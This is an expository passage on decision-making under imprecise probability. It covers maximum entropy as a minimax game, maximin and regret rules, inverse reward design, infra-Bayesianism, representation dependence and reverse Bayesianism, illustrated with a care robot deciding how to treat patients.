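Grünwald's reading of maximum entropy as a strategy for limiting losses leads to two positions, both called minimax. The first selects the single refined distribution that minimises the agent's worst-case expected loss. The second keeps the whole credal set and ranks acts by how badly each could turn out. The distribution selected by the first position looks like a belief, but using it as one causes trouble.

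### Maximum entropy as a prediction game

In Grünwald's game, the agent announces a distribution Q over the refined states, Nature chooses the true distribution P from the credal set, and a state x then occurs. The agent loses −log Q(x), which is small if Q made x likely and grows without limit as Q(x) approaches 0. Grünwald's Theorem 1 applies when the credal set comes from fixing some expected values. Every refinement qualifies, because a cell's probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 inside the cell and 0 outside it. The theorem has two parts:

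- The maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss, and no other distribution matches it.
- Its expected loss is the same under every P in the credal set.

The second part is easy to check for a refinement. The maximum-entropy lift gives each state in a cell the same probability, so the loss depends only on which cell occurs, and each cell has the same probability under every admissible P. For the medicine, the expected loss is 1.37 bits whatever share of calm patients is sedated. The first part follows because any other Q has a larger expected loss if the true distribution is the maximum-entropy one, so its worst case must exceed 1.37 bits. For example, a Q that splits the probability of "calm" one to four between content and sedated has an expected loss of 0.76 bits if every calm patient is sedated, but 2.56 bits if every one is content.

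Grünwald uses a lottery to explain why an agent would want to minimise this loss. Tickets for every state cost the same, and a winning ticket returns a fixed multiple of its price. An agent that bets once maximises its expected winnings by putting everything on the most probable state. If it reinvests its capital every round, that policy eventually ruins it. In the long run, the agent does better with Kelly gambling, which divides its capital among the states in proportion to their probabilities. By Theorem 1, an agent that knows only the credal set maximises its guaranteed growth rate by betting in the maximum-entropy proportions.

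Suppose a winning ticket returns three times its price, and the robot bets on how each medicated patient will turn out. With the equal split, its capital grows by about 16% a round in the long run, whatever share of calm patients is sedated. With the one-to-four split, it would grow by 77% a round if all of them were sedated, but shrink by about half each round if all of them were content. (If the tickets pay different odds, the odds play the role of the measure M.)

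The robot can therefore predict its own average loss correctly even if its distribution is wrong. Grünwald also proves that the only other expected values with this guarantee are those the constraints already fix, namely the expected values of a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained quantities. The pulled-back utility qualifies because it is constant within each cell, but a utility that values content and sedated patients differently does not. So if sedation is worth 0.5, Theorem 1 does not guarantee the value of 0.675 that the equal split assigns to the medicine.

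### A different entropy for each decision

Most of the robot's decisions are nothing like Kelly gambling. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the result to other losses. They define the generalized entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss an agent could achieve if it knew that distribution to be the true one:

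H(P) = the minimum over acts a of the expected value of L(x, a) under P

With logarithmic loss, H(P) is ordinary entropy. If the agent has to name the state and loses 1 for a wrong answer, H(P) is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest state. If it has to estimate a number and loses the square of its error, H(P) is the variance.

With finitely many states and acts, and a closed credal set that contains every mixture of its members, the smallest worst-case expected loss equals the largest generalized entropy in the set. The distribution with that entropy is the least favourable one for the decision. The agent's safest strategy, which may involve choosing between acts at random, is always a best response to that distribution.

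Suppose the patient is calm, and the robot has to decide whether to sound an alarm for sedation. The loss is 4 for missing a sedated patient, 1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct decision. If p is the probability of sedation, silence has an expected loss of 4p and the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p. The generalized entropy is the smaller of the two, and it peaks where they are equal, at p = 0.2. If the loss for missing a sedated patient is 9 instead, the peak is at p = 0.1.

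| Decision | Least favourable probability of sedation, given calm |
|---|---|
| Predicting the state under logarithmic loss | 0.5 |
| Alarm, where a miss costs 4 | 0.2 |
| Alarm, where a miss costs 9 | 0.1 |
| Medicine or talking, if sedation is worth 0.5 and talking never sedates | anything from 0.67 to 1 |

The robot has the same evidence about sedation in every row. The probability of sedation falls as a missed case becomes more serious, because the least favourable distribution is the one that makes the decision hardest. If the loss from a miss is 9, a probability well above 0.1 would make sounding the alarm an easy choice. Anyone who read the 0.1 as a forecast would wrongly conclude that sedation is rare. If the robot reused the 0.2 from the alarm decision when choosing a treatment, it would value the medicine at 0.81 and prefer it to talking, although the medicine could be worth as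 little as 0.45.

The least favourable distribution may not determine the safest act, even for the decision it was derived for. At p = 0.2, sounding the alarm and staying silent both have an expected loss of 0.8. To find the safest strategy, the robot has to return to the credal set. It should sound the alarm with probability 0.8, which gives an expected loss of 0.8 whether the patient is content or sedated. If it can't randomise, it should always sound the alarm, since its loss is then at most 1. Grünwald and Dawid give a similar example, in which maximising entropy doesn't help find the safest act.

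They don't recommend either minimax or maximum entropy, and they warn that the known conflicts between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating carry over to their general version. One referee told them they had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

Minimax and ordinary maximum entropy can also disagree under logarithmic loss if the credal set lacks some mixtures of its members. A refinement alone never produces such a set, but either-or evidence can. Suppose the robot learns, to use Grünwald's numbers, that a new drug sedates either 10% or 95% of the patients it calms. Ordinary maximum entropy selects 0.1, because 0.95 is further from an even chance. If the true rate is 95%, that choice has an expected loss of 3.16 bits. The minimax probability is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 1 bit at either rate. Grünwald calls 0.1 a "dangerous guess" and prefers 0.5. The drug's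 true rate can't be 50%, but 0.5 is still a sensible probability for the next patient, since a robot that thought the two rates equally likely would assign 0.525.

### Ranking acts by their worst case

Strat (2013) points out in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* that no theory can prescribe an act from insufficient information without a further assumption. The maximin rule adds the assumption that the agent should judge each act by its lower expected utility, which is the sum of the worst utility in each set weighted by the set's mass.

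For the vacuous extension of a probability distribution, only the cells carry mass, so this becomes the sum of P(c) times the lowest utility in the cell of c. The robot could get the same ranking within the coarse model by lowering each state's utility to that of its worst sub-state. If sedation is worth 0.5, "calm" falls from 1 to 0.5. Talking is then worth 0.3, the medicine 0.45 and calling the nurse 0.5, so the robot calls the nurse. If it knows that talking never sedates anyone, talking keeps its value of 0.6 and the robot talks.

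In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preference. Some of these also hold for expected utility. For example, the agent can compare any two acts, its preferences are transitive, and it never prefers an act that does worse in every state. Two axioms set the theory apart:

- If the agent mixes each of two acts with the same guaranteed outcome, its preference between them stays the same. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third act.
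- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it finds a coin toss between them at least as good as either.

The second axiom expresses a preference for hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. But if a fair coin decides which bet to make, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. An agent that satisfies all the axioms acts as if it had a set of distributions and ranked acts by their lowest expected utility under any distribution in that set. The axioms don't determine the set, so they don't show that it should be the credal set of the vacuous extension.

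Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, start from the evidence instead. In their example, a shopkeeper knows what share of customers own a cheap, medium or expensive television. Customers replace their set with one from the same price range or the next one up, and the shopkeeper knows nothing about which they will choose. The robot similarly has exact probabilities for the coarse states and none within the cells. Jaffray and Wakker's neutrality axiom requires indifference between acts that produce the same belief function over outcomes, so the number of refined states that lead to each outcome doesn't matter.

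Jaffray and Wakker also weaken the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. Most people violate it with Ellsberg's urn, because their choice between two bets changes when a yellow ball wins a prize under both. Jaffray and Wakker keep the principle only for events with exact probabilities. For the robot, "distressed" has an exact probability but "sedated" does not.

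These axioms don't require pessimism, since ranking acts by their upper expected utility satisfies them too. A common compromise, the Hurwicz criterion, weights the lower expected utility by α, called the pessimism index, and the upper one by 1 − α. If the medicine is worth between 0.45 and 0.9, the robot prefers it to talking when α is below two thirds. Evidence about patients doesn't determine α. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, don't require a complete ranking. Their axioms give each act a utility interval inside the range from lower to upper expected utility, so some acts remain unranked.

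### Minimax regret

An act's regret in a state is how much less utility it yields there than the best available act. Denœux's review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes how Ronald Yager extended minimax regret to mass functions. The agent finds each act's largest regret in each set, averages these regrets using the masses as weights, and picks the act with the lowest average. If all the mass lies on single states, the rule agrees with expected utility.

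Harm that no act can prevent does not add to regret. Suppose some calm patients have an undetected illness that will be equally harmful whatever the robot does. If this is the worst state in the cell for every act, maximin gives every act the same score. Regret in that state is zero, so minimax regret can still distinguish the acts by their effects on calm patients without the illness.

The drawback is that an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. In the alarm example where a miss costs 4, the largest regret is 1 for the alarm and 4 for silence, so the robot sounds the alarm. Now suppose it could also take the patient for a walk, which gains 3.5 if the patient is content and costs 10 if the patient is sedated. The alarm's regret for a content patient rises to 4.5, because the robot gives up the 3.5 from the walk and also pays 1 for a false alarm. The largest regret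 is still 4 for silence, and it is 10 for the walk. The robot now stays silent, even though it rejects the walk and has learned nothing about the patient.

A defender can reply that regret compares a result with what the agent could have achieved, so it should change when the options do. A designer could also fix the menu in advance. Neither reply makes it sensible to stay silent about a possibly sedated patient because a walk was available. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) uses regret more modestly, to shorten a list of options. In its example, one act out of five is ruled out because another beats it by at least 0.4 under every distribution in the credal set. The credal set doesn't select one of the remaining four, so a regret rule recommends as many of them as a fixed budget allows.

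### Worst cases over values

Worst-case choice can also deal with missing utilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, and forgets that there might be lava. Inverse reward design treats her function as evidence about what she wants, assuming that she probably chose one that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so a function that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The inference therefore leaves the value of lava open.

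The robot then samples reward functions from its inferred distribution and chooses the path that does best under the least favourable sample. In grid simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took Alice's function literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. The task was much harder for every method when Alice defined her rewards on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

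In the care robot example, sedation corresponds to lava. If the designer's examples included only patients who were content, sedation could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Suppose again that the medicine calms patients only by sedating them. The medicine's worst-case value is then 0, so the robot talks to the patient instead of giving it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this answer depends on where the robot sets the zero of each reward function. Let s be the unknown value of sedation, so that the medicine is worth 0.9s and talking is worth 0.6. Subtracting the medicine's value from both acts does not change which is better for any particular s, but the medicine now scores 0 and talking scores 0.6 − 0.9s, which is −0.3 if s is 1. The worst-case rule therefore selects the medicine. In general, the rule selects whichever act serves as the zero point unless another act is better under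 every reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward the environment offered overall. Average training behaviour worked best, which they think was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary. Taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for a whole path, since a single sampled function then had to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain at a time.

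The method makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect the robot will need to ask its designer further questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compared the worst-case rule with a penalty on the variance of the reward. Both led to more predictable results than ordinary planning but also kept the robot close to where it started.

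### When one bad possibility decides

A related objection applies to worst cases over beliefs. Suppose the robot refines "calm" again and recognises a third possibility, a severe allergic reaction that is worth −100 and does not yet show. The vacuous extension allows every calm patient to be in this state, so the medicine's lower expected utility drops to −90. The robot causes this drop just by considering the reaction, even though it has no evidence that the reaction ever occurs.

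Defenders can blame the credal set, since even weak evidence about the reaction can greatly raise the medicine's lower expected utility. If at most one calm patient in 10,000 has the reaction and sedation is worth 0.5, that utility is 0.44, almost the same as before. But the robot may need many observations to get such evidence. With the near-vacuous prior described earlier and w = 2, the medicine's lower expected utility is still −0.88 after 100 content patients in a row. After 1,000 it is 0.72, and the robot would choose the medicine over talking. That much caution may be appropriate for a reaction this serious, but the robot would need as much evidence about every other remote harm it could imagine.

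### Keeping to a plan

Worst-case choice can also make an agent abandon its own plans. The earlier bet costs 0.4 and returns 1 if a fair coin lands heads. If the agent can buy it only after hearing whether that coin matches the second coin, whose bias is unknown, its best plan beforehand is to buy the bet whether or not the coins match. But either answer dilates its probability of heads, so it then declines the bet.

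An agent could avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, gets a similar result by changing how the agent updates. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* credits the theory to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, and describes its basic objects, infradistributions, as a generalisation of credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the update. Each member of such a set pairs a scaled probability distribution with a number called the offset. When the agent learns something, it discards the outcomes it has ruled out but adds their expected utility under its plan to the offset.

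Let p be the second coin's probability of heads, and suppose the coins match. If the agent planned to buy the bet after a mismatch too, the offset is (1 − p)/2. Buying the bet now adds p/2, which makes 0.5 for every p. Keeping the money adds 0.2, for a total that could be as low as 0.2. So the agent buys the bet, as it planned. (The full update also rescales these values, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

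The agent's choice now depends on things it knows did not happen. If nobody would have offered the bet after a mismatch, the offset would be 0.2 for every p. Buying the bet could then be worth as little as 0.2, while keeping the money would be worth 0.4, so the agent would keep its money. In both cases it has the same evidence about the coin and is offered the same bet. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a rational agent should judge single acts or whole plans.

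Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in an environment whose probabilities were partly unknown. The agent can also average over hypotheses when there are grounds for weighting them, and use the worst case only for the rest. This partly answers the objection about remote harms, although someone still has to supply the weights.

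Infra-Bayesianism also has its own rule for refinement, called the pullback. *Regularized e-processes* (2024) notes that carrying a distribution back along a map such as q usually gives a class of distributions. The pullback keeps all of them. For an ordinary coarse distribution, this class is the credal set of the vacuous extension. To evaluate an act, the agent assigns each coarse state the lowest utility in its cell and then takes the coarse expectation. The result is the lower expected utility that the maximin rule uses, so the two approaches rank acts the same way until the agent learns something new.

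## Whether the answer may depend on how finely states are divided

A method is representation dependent if describing the same situation with different or finer states changes its answers. The equal split gives every member of a cell the same share, so its answers depend on how many members the cell has. The vacuous extension does not use that number, and the maximin rule depends only on the worst utility in each cell. People who favour different lifts disagree about whether representation dependence is a fault.

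### One situation, several answers

In an example from Grünwald, an experiment has three possible outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, and nobody knows anything else about it. Mr X can tell all three apart, so maximum entropy gives him a probability of 1/3 for outcome 1. Mrs Y can tell only whether the outcome is 1, so maximum entropy gives her 1/2. Neither has evidence that would explain the disagreement.

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask how likely an object is to be colourful when we know nothing about it. If "colourful" is the only proposition in the language, maximum entropy gives 1/2. If the language instead has the propositions "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, the probability rises to 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations make the object colourful. If an object can have at most one colour,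 there are four states, including "colourless", and the probability is 3/4.

The natural description isn't always obvious. Suppose half of all birds fly. The propositions "bird" and "flies" have four possible combinations, and maximum entropy gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. The propositions "bird" and "flying bird" have only three, because every flying bird is a bird, and the probability of "bird" becomes 2/3. The probability is lower under the first description because that description also divides non-birds into those that fly and those that don't.

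In all these examples the agent maximises entropy separately for each description. Holding the coarse probabilities fixed preserves the total for each cell, but the shares inside it can still change. After a dose, splitting the calm cell equally gives "sedated" a probability of 0.45. If the refined model also distinguishes light from heavy sedation, the cell has three members instead of two, and sedation gets 0.6 in total.

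The order of discovery can also affect the probabilities. A robot that first splits "calm" into content and sedated, and later splits sedated into two kinds, will keep the total for sedated at 0.45 and give each kind 0.225. A robot that discovers all three states at once gives each 0.3. The two robots end up with the same model and the same evidence but different probabilities. The vacuous extension, like the pulled-back utility, gives the same result with or without an intermediate model.

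### What full independence rules out

Halpern and Koller examine whether any useful inference procedure can avoid representation dependence, and their answer covers a very general class of procedures. Each procedure takes all the distributions that satisfy a set of constraints, called a knowledge base, and selects some or all of them. It then draws every conclusion that holds under all the selected distributions. Maximum entropy selects the distributions with the highest entropy. Logical entailment keeps them all, so it draws only the conclusions that the constraints guarantee, which can be very weak. For example, if the only constraint is that at least 90% of birds fly, it gives only the trivial conclusion that the fraction of red birds that fly is between 0 and 1.

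A change of representation is a map from the events of one model to the events of another. It must preserve "or" and "not", and one event must imply another exactly when the first's image implies the second's. The refining ρ, which sends each coarse set to the matching refined set, is such a map. The implication condition excludes maps that add information, such as one that sends two unrelated events to the same event. A procedure is representation independent if it draws corresponding conclusions before and after every such change.

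Their main theorem about these procedures covers knowledge bases with no probabilistic content, which state only that some event T is certain. On such knowledge bases, every representation-independent procedure is essentially logical entailment. An event that contains all of T gets probability 1, and one that shares no member with T gets probability 0. For any other event, the strongest possible conclusion is that its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. (The word "essentially" is needed because entailment doesn't exclude the two endpoints.)

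If a procedure with no information gave "colourful" a probability of at least 0.1, it would also have to give "red" at least 0.1, because "red or not" has the same logical structure as "colourful or not". The same holds for every other colour, so with eleven mutually exclusive colours the total would exceed 1. Any other positive lower bound fails in the same way if there are enough colours. The same argument applied to "not colourful" rules out every upper bound below 1.

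The theorem doesn't extend to all knowledge bases. Halpern and Koller claimed a broader result in 1995, but Jaeger showed that it was false. One counterexample is a procedure that concludes an event has a probability of at least 1/3 when the only information is that its probability is at least 1/4, and that otherwise adds nothing to entailment. This procedure is contrived, but it is representation independent on finite models. To get entailment for every knowledge base, Halpern and Koller need a stronger condition called robustness. It requires that all conclusions about the old vocabulary stay the same when new information relates that vocabulary to another one without restricting what was possible in the old.

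Halpern and Koller's result about independence matters more in practice. Maximum entropy treats two subjects as independent when nothing in the knowledge base connects them, and many people consider this one of its main attractions. Halpern and Koller prove that no representation-independent procedure can do the same.

A fair coin and an object of unknown colour show the conflict. Let c be the probability that the object is colourful.

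1. By default, the colour is independent of the coin, so "heads and colourful" has probability c/2.
2. We can describe the same four possibilities by whether the coin and the object match, where heads matches colourful and tails matches colourless. The coin is still fair and nothing we know connects it to matching, so by default matching is also independent of the coin.
3. The probability of a match is c/2 + (1 − c)/2, which is 1/2. "Heads and a match" must therefore have probability 1/4.
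4. But "heads and a match" is the same event as "heads and colourful", so c/2 = 1/4 and c = 1/2.

Representation independence would then require "red", "blue" and "green" to each have a probability of 1/2 as well, which is impossible if the colours are mutually exclusive.

An agent that updates by conditioning therefore can't be fully representation independent and still ignore irrelevant news. If the care robot were fully representation independent and learned that a patient's bed number was even, it would have no general justification for leaving its other probabilities unchanged. Full representation independence means giving up much more than the ability to guess 1/2.

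### Invariance under some changes

Halpern and Koller compromise by requiring the same answers only under reasonable changes of representation. We may want to refine "colourful" into red, blue and green, but there is no reason to give "red" the same probability as "sparrow".

The construction starts with a set of prior distributions for each representation. When the agent learns new constraints, it changes each prior as little as the constraints allow, measured by relative entropy. The resulting procedure is invariant under a given change of representation exactly when every prior for either representation has a counterpart for the other that gives matching events the same probabilities.

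Maximum entropy starts from one uniform prior, so it is invariant under changes that split every state into the same number of parts. If the robot divided all three of its coarse states by whether the patient's bed number was odd or even, the uniform priors on three and six states would agree. The uniform priors before and after the split would disagree if the robot split only "calm". At the other extreme, the agent can start with every prior that gives all events except the impossible and certain ones a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It is then invariant under all changes, but its conclusions are essentially those of entailment.

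An intermediate set of priors can keep the default assumption of independence. For the coin and the object, the agent uses every prior under which the two are independent. It then treats them as independent, and its answers stay the same under any change that redescribes each of them separately, but not under the change to "match", which mixes the coin with the object. It also has no definite probability for "colourful", because its priors assign different probabilities to it. The compromise therefore works only if somebody can say which redescriptions are reasonable, and this may be hard to do in advance for a robot that learns its own states.

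Jaeger's remedy doesn't need such a list. The agent finds the coarsest partition of its states that can still express the constraints, then maximises entropy over the blocks of that partition and leaves the probabilities inside each block open. In his example of life on Mars, the only constraint is that the probability of life is at most 0.9. The method gives life a probability of 0.5 whether or not the model distinguishes plants from animals, and the probability of plant life can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

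When an agent knows the coarse probabilities and refines its model, the blocks in the representation-independent version of maximum entropy are the coarse cells. The probabilities of these cells are already fixed, so maximising entropy over them changes nothing, and the method doesn't constrain how probability is divided within each cell. It therefore gives the same credal set as the vacuous extension.

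Jaeger acknowledges two drawbacks, a loss of precision and the fact that small changes in the constraints can change the answer abruptly. With an upper limit of 0.999 on the probability of life on Mars, the answer is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 for any higher limit below 1. But if the limit is exactly 1, the constraint excludes nothing, the partition has only one block, and the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Jaeger defends this jump by arguing that stating any limit at all introduces life on Mars as a concept the model has to account for.

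### Which questions have stable answers

Grünwald attributes the problem to the measure M, which gives each state a weight. Suppose an agent carries its measure over whenever it changes its list of states, so that each old state's weight equals the total weight of its parts. Maximum entropy then gives the same answer to every question that both models can express. For example, Mrs Y would agree with Mr X on 1/3 if she used his measure. In the betting game, a new representation changes which tickets are on sale, and the measure adjusts the odds so that the game stays essentially the same. Answers depend on the representation only when the agent adopts a new uniform measure for each new list.

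Often the agent has no reason to choose any particular measure. If it then allows all of them, maximum entropy gives a definite answer only where the constraints already determine one. Grünwald partly solves this problem by putting a uniform measure on the values of the observed quantities rather than on the states. He proves that the answers are then stable for exactly those quantities that the observed ones determine.

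For example, suppose the robot hears only that patients on another ward have an average score of 0.5, where "calm" scores 1, "nurse attending" 0.5 and "distressed" 0. The observed quantity is the score, which has three possible values. A uniform measure on those values gives each coarse state a probability of 1/3, however finely the robot divides "calm". A uniform measure on the robot's four refined states would instead give "calm" a probability of 0.37.

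The score doesn't show whether a calm patient is sedated, so the probability of "sedated" could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, depending on how the calm cell's weight is divided. Grünwald regards any specific answer to such a question as basically arbitrary and advises against using maximum entropy to answer it.

A stable answer can still be wrong. The robot would also hear an average score of 0.5 if half the patients were calm and half distressed. But if the agent knows the coarse probabilities, as the robot does after a dose, maximum entropy leaves them unchanged, so the answers it gives to coarse questions, such as the medicine's value under the pulled-back utility, are correct as well as stable. If sedation has its own utility, though, the value that the equal split gives the medicine depends on how the states are listed.

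### Counting under every refinement

The pignistic probability, which divides each mass equally among the members of its set, also depends on the frame. Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, notes that the choice of frame is often largely arbitrary. He therefore considers all the refinements of a frame and the pignistic probabilities and decisions they lead to. His main result is that considering all refinements is equivalent to the standard belief-function approach, which uses lower and upper expected utilities.

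We can reconstruct the reason from the medicine. Suppose contentment is worth 1, sedation 0.2 and distress 0. Divide "sedated" into k kinds that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the patient's bed number, so that each kind is still worth 0.2. The calm cell then has k + 1 members, and the medicine's pignistic expected utility is

0.9 × (1 + 0.2k) / (k + 1) = 0.18 + 0.72 / (k + 1)

| Kinds of sedated patient | Probability of "content" | Probability of sedation | Value of the medicine |
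|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.252 |
| Limit as k grows | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The limit, 0.18, is the medicine's lower expected utility. Dividing "content" instead pushes the value up towards 0.9, the upper expected utility. With j kinds of content patient and k kinds of sedated patient, the probability of "content" is j/(j + k) times that of "calm". By choosing j and k, we can make this any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, so we can bring the value as close as we like to any number from 0.18 to 0.9.

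The argument also works for other mass functions. No refinement of this kind can take the value below the lower expected utility, because the average utility in a set is never lower than the worst utility in it. We can approach this bound even when the sets overlap by dividing the worst state into a huge number of parts, the next worst into far fewer, and so on, so that the worst state in each set receives nearly all of that set's mass.

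These divisions can change what the robot does. Suppose talking is worth 0.6 because it never sedates anyone. With one kind of content patient and one kind of sedated patient, the medicine is worth 0.54, so the robot talks. If the robot distinguishes two kinds of content patient, the medicine is worth 0.66, so it gives the medicine, although it has learned nothing about how often the medicine sedates patients. An agent that trusts only preferences that hold under every refinement would not rank the two acts, just as it would not if it used the credal set.

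Under Smets's betting frames, dividing states by bed number would have no effect, because states that always carry the same stake count as one. But any difference in utility, however small, would make two states count separately. If light and heavy sedation are both worth 0.2, they count as one state and the medicine is worth 0.54. If heavy sedation is worth 0.19, they count as two, and the medicine's value drops to about 0.42. It is hard to defend lowering the probability of contentment from 0.45 to 0.3 because heavy sedation is worth 0.01 less.

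### Learning without a fixed list of outcomes

The representation invariance principle of the statistician Peter Walley (1996) requires that conclusions from observations not depend on the sample space we use to represent the observations and the events we want to predict. His standard problem is a bag of marbles whose contents are completely unknown. We may not even know which colours are possible, so we have no list of colours over which to spread probability equally.

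In one of Walley's data sets, one of six marbles drawn is red. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over all possible proportions of k colours gives the next marble a probability of (1 + 1)/(6 + k) of being red. This is 1/4 if the list of colours is just "red" and "not red", 1/5 if it has four colours and 1/8 if it has ten. Walley's alternative is the imprecise Dirichlet model, the near-vacuous prior that earlier let the robot learn about sedation. With a prior weight of 2, its interval for red is 1/8 to 3/8, however many colours are on the list. Before any draws the interval is 0 to 1, so the model is consistent with Halpern and Koller's theorem about starting from no information.

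The uniform prior adds one imaginary marble for every colour on the list, so a longer list adds more prior weight. Walley's model instead fixes the total prior weight at w and allows every way of dividing it among the colours. If we pool red and green into one category, their combined share of w can still be anything between 0 and 1. The interval is a weighted average of the observed frequency and complete ignorance, the full range from 0 to 1. After six draws, the observed frequency of 1/6 has a weight of 3/4. After 600 draws with 100 red marbles, it has a weight of more than 99%, and the interval narrows to about 0.166 to 0.169.

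de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, put the principle in terms of pooling. Suppose we want to predict whether the next ball from an urn will be red or green. We might list the categories as red, green, blue and any other colour, or as red-or-green, blue, yellow and any other colour. The prediction should be the same with both lists. They also study a stronger version, designed for agents that start out ignorant, and leave open how far Walley's model is unique in satisfying it.

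The robot's interval for sedation after seeing 8 sedated patients among 10 calm ones therefore stays the same if the robot later distinguishes five depths of sedation. But if the robot recorded only that the ten patients were calm, the interval is still 0 to 1. The invariance principle removes the effect of how the states are listed, and the robot still needs to observe which calm patients are sedated to narrow the interval.

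### Whether the choice of states carries information

Defenders of the equal split can accept all these results and still deny that representation dependence is a fault, arguing that the choice of language carries information. Halpern and Koller give this view some support. They note that machine-learning researchers have long accepted that learning from data requires some bias, and they see a knowledge base's vocabulary as one place where its designer's bias enters.

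The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská defend maximum entropy in the same way. Paris had proved that if a method always selects a single distribution, replacing a proposition with a compound of new ones will sometimes change its answers. Jaeger reports that Paris and Vencovská later argued that we shouldn't want a method to avoid this, because whether someone writes "life" or "plant life or animal life" is relevant information that may reasonably affect what we infer.

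This is convincing when there is a good reason for the list. Grünwald gives the example of a die that may be loaded. Its six faces are physically alike, so it is natural to have one state for each face and weight them equally. Someone who divided the outcomes into "six" and "not six" and gave each a probability of 1/2 would ignore what they know about dice.

Halpern and Koller see a problem with letting vocabulary affect probability when the vocabulary comes from an agent's sensors. In their example, one agent has sensors for temperature and motion, and another for colour and distance. Both can talk about the distance to a certain tree, and neither has observed anything yet. If vocabulary affects probability, they may disagree about the distance, and each would have to change its mind if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable, and conclude that the right position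 lies between ignoring the representation and accepting whatever follows from it.

The care robot is more like these agents than like someone rolling a die. Its states are the distinctions that its instruments and learning method happen to pick up. A sensitive heart monitor might separate five depths of sedation but only one kind of contentment. The equal split would then give sedation a probability of 0.75 after a dose because of the monitor's resolution, not because of anything about the medicine. If the designer chose the states to reflect how common they are, it would be better to give the robot those weights as an explicit measure, which it can carry over when it next refines its model.

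## Whether refinement should leave the old probabilities unchanged

Like every conservative lift, an explicit measure would keep each cell's total fixed when the robot refined its model again. These methods all assume that discovering a distinction is no reason to change the old states' probabilities. Philosophers and economists have debated that assumption in work on awareness growth, in which someone starts to consider possibilities they had overlooked.

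### Reverse Bayesianism

When an agent learns by conditioning, it rules out some states and scales up the rest, so the ratios among the remaining probabilities stay the same. In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed that the ratios should also stay the same when the agent gains states. For any two old states s and t with positive probability,

P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t)

They called this rule reverse Bayesianism and derived it from axioms about choice. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate the framework with a student choosing between two graduate schools, each of which could lead to a research job or a teaching job. A state specifies which job each school would lead to, so there are four. If the student hears of a third school, each state splits in two, which is a refinement. If the student instead realises that a school could also lead to a private-sector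 job, the four states become nine, which is an expansion.

The axioms fall into three groups:

- On any one list of states, the agent chooses as if it had a single probability distribution.
- Its attitude to risk stays the same, so it ranks lotteries over the old consequences as it did before.
- Its preferences between acts that differ only in the old states also stay the same.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting a prize if state s occurs and getting a two-thirds chance of the same prize if either s or t occurs. The agent then treats s as twice as likely as t. The axioms preserve this indifference when awareness grows, so they also preserve the ratio.

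After a refinement, the old states still cover every possibility, so keeping their ratios fixed also keeps their probabilities fixed, and the rule is equivalent to requiring a conservative lift. After an expansion, the rule shrinks all the old probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the robot has talked to the patient, then realises that the patient may have left the ward and gives this a probability of 0.1. "Calm" falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and "distressed" from 0.4 to 0.36.

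*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives a betting argument for lowering your old probabilities when you become aware of a new possibility. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You would pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3, one on each view. Once you realise that Jan might be a leftist, the three bets together might lose you £3 and can never make a profit. Refinement gives you no such reason to change the old probabilities.

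Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide a cell, or how much probability a new state should get in an expansion. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum add an assumption that selects one answer. In models Schipper developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier, reverse Bayesianism is a consistency condition between descriptions. It lets a theorist vary what people are aware of without varying their information.

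### Two cases with the same numbers

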